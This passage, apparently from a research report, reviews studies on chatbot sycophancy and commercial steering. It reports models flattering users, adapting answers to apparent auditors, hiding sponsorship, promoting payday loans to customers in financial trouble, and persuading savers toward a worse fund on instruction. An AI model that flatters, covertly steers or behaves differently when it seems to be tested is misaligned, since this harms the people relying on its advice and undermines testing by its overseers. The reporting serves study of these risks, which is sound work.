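Results also depend on how researchers access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested four models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that sycophancy differed between the ordinary chat products and the interfaces that software developers use. In one of its tests, a model is given each side of the same quarrel separately and asked whether the speaker is in the wrong. It counts as sycophantic if it clears both sides. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly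 used the developer interfaces, so their results may not match what ordinary users see.

A model may even adapt its answers to whoever seems to be testing it. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that standard tests of political bias partly measure this adaptation.

### Whether flattery changes decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment with 1,500 people, who each made ten of the 30 decisions. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and for some decisions they then talked to a chatbot. It gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chatbot. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had expected such people to move further apart.

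This is probably because even one-sided replies contained facts and counterarguments that people had not considered. People who expect flattery can also discount it, as wary clients do with an adviser's sales talk in Inderst and Ottaviani's model. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting arguments rose from 62% to 77%. People with opposite leanings then ended up about as far apart as without advice, so the extra flattery cancelled the benefit but did not push people towards extremes.

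Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's trial, in which users liked the flattering update. But those users may have liked other changes in the update, and people may welcome flattery about their own lives more than flattery about an investing exercise.

### How advertising in chatbots works

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which was reaching 89 countries.

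According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements help pay for the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. They are labelled, appear apart from the answer and do not influence it. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. An OpenAI help page adds that the advertising system is separate from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter answers. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the advertising system has its own language model, which infers what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers.

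Microsoft says sponsored content should not influence its chatbot's answers, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic study of chatbot pricing. Google has shown ads in the desktop version of AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, since May 2025 (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026).

If these descriptions are accurate, the model giving the advice has no reason to favour an advertiser, but the company still does, because it earns more when advertising works. The FCA found a similar conflict in a joint venture between a British advice firm and an insurer.

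OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced better tools for measuring what advertisements achieve, including ways for advertisers to send back sales data. Nothing in the company's statements suggests that it uses these data to train ChatGPT's answers, but a training reward based on them would work much like a commission. Outsiders could look for signs of bias by checking whether ChatGPT recommends a company more often after the company starts advertising, compared with similar companies that don't advertise. Cookson and colleagues used payment records in a similar way to study recommended funds on investment platforms.

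Restricting advertising may have side effects. In the *Monetizing Intelligence* model, a cap on advertising makes ads less of a nuisance but also reduces the revenue that pays for better answers. The platform then redesigns its free and paid plans, so users do not necessarily gain.

### Telling a model to favour a sponsor

A company that runs its own sales chatbot can instruct the model to favour a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated a flight-booking service that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model favour those airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price.

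Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, the customer asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Models often mentioned a sponsored flight anyway, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. They said nothing false about the flights, though some left out the price.

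We would expect an adviser on commission to push harder when the commission is larger. Wu and colleagues told the models that the company earned a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%, and varied how much money the customer had. Most models' recommendations depended on the customer's means, but less consistently on the commission. Some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. Still, the result suggests that the models were mostly following an instruction rather than weighing the commission.

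Adding an instruction to serve only the customer made most models recommend the cheaper flight more often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often chose the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. The original suggestion to favour sponsors remained in the prompt, so the test shows that a second instruction may fail to cancel the first. It doesn't show what happens when a company deletes the original suggestion. Newer models may also behave differently.

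Customers can sometimes protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment, ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. The rate fell to 1.0% when the customer first asked for a neutral table of the options. In two older OpenAI models, the same request lowered the rate from 53% to zero. But a comparison helps only if the customer knows to ask for one and has a good alternative. When the system prompt promoted payday lenders and a customer in financial trouble asked for help, those two OpenAI models promoted a payday loan in all 200 trials.

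*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how people respond to this kind of steering. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. The last column of the table shows what share of the books that participants identified as promoted were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion were scored as zero.

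| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

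Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made no significant difference until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. In that case, labels helped people notice the promotion but did not significantly reduce its effect. The advertisements OpenAI describes are closer to the second row than the third, because the model that talks to the user does not promote the product.

### Savers choosing between two fund providers

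The experiment closest to financial advice is reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Researchers at the University of Bayreuth in Germany ran it online. Each saver decided how much to invest in an index fund in each of six periods, up to 100 units of experimental money, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

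If a saver invests x units each time, the final value is proportional to (x − 2) × 0.91 with A and (x − 6) × 0.97 with B. A is therefore better for anyone investing less than about 67 units, and B is better above that. Someone who invests 45 does better with A, by 39.1 to 37.8, and someone who invests 100 does better with B, by 91.2 to 89.2. The index's performance doesn't change which is better, so the researchers knew the right answer for every saver, which is rarely possible with real advice.

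Some savers consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random. The researchers told half of these savers only that it was an AI adviser, and the other half that it came from their bank, which would earn a bonus depending on which provider they chose. Other savers consulted a person who would earn £2.50 if the saver chose a particular provider. Without advice, 63.7% of savers chose the better provider.

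| Source of advice | Chose better provider when adviser promoted it | Chose better provider when adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral description | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the saver's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Even the chatbot described as neutral was instructed to promote a provider, so no saver consulted a chatbot that was free to recommend whichever provider was better. In a separate check, the researchers replaced that instruction with a neutral request and gave the model 1,000 investment amounts. The model picked the better provider 99% of the time. Neutral advice would therefore probably have raised the share of good choices to around 87%, the share when the chatbot described as neutral promoted the better provider.

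When the chatbot promoted the worse fund for the bank's benefit, only 35.2% of savers chose well, far fewer than with no advice. Telling savers about the bank's interest made no detectable difference, but they still did not know which choice paid the bank. A more specific warning might have worked better, although the labels in the book experiment identified the promoted titles and had little effect.

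The ability to choose well alone gave savers limited protection against bad advice. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better provider without advice, but only about 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one.

The chatbot was more persuasive than ordinary people paid commission, whichever provider it promoted. Its lead over financial advisers was smaller, and less certain because only 200 advisers took part. The experiment covered only one choice between invented funds, so it cannot show whether savers would learn to distrust a chatbot that had misled them.

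### Incentives in instructions and incentives in training

GPT-5 mini promoted the worse fund or picked the better one depending only on its instructions, with the same parameters in both cases. A company can therefore end this kind of bias by deleting a few lines of text. Greubel and colleagues tested the neutral request separately, so they did not test deleting the instruction partway through a conversation, when the model's earlier sales talk would still be in the conversation. Vaid's AI agents often kept cheating when the record of an earlier cheat remained in the conversation, so a company that drops a sponsor should probably start new conversations too.

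Deleting an instruction does not remove a preference that a model learned in training. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) studied a model that rates how well advertisements match a search, not an adviser. After training on 700,000 examples, the model favoured one retailer. The preference remained when the researchers removed a random half of that retailer's examples and retrained the model. It shrank when they instead removed half of the examples that rated the retailer's advertisements as good or fair, and retrained the model. The balance of good and bad ratings mattered more than the number of examples.

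An instruction can also hide something a model has learned. *LLM unbranding* (2026) tried to stop models from reproducing the names and distinctive features of 20 brands. Methods that changed the parameters only partly succeeded, while carefully chosen system prompts worked much better. But a prompt doesn't change the parameters, so the brands could reappear if someone deleted the prompt. Similarly, on the night of 27 April 2025, OpenAI used new instructions to restrain a version of GPT-4o that still had a learned habit of flattery.

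For the client, the sponsor instruction is the closest of these cases to a commission. A seller pays, the advice favours its product, and the client usually cannot tell. But the company that writes the instruction receives the money, and the model is like a salaried employee whose manager tells her which fund to promote. Banning the payment would remove the company's motive, and the bias should stop as soon as the company deleted the instruction.

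The thumbs-up reward changed the model itself, as years of commission may change what an adviser believes, but no seller paid for it. The reward resembled the bonus in Luo and colleagues' first experiment, which depended on how highly the client rated the adviser. If a model were rewarded in training whenever a user bought a sponsor's product, it would learn to favour such products, and banning the sponsor's payments would not undo what it had learned. None of these experiments trained a model this way.
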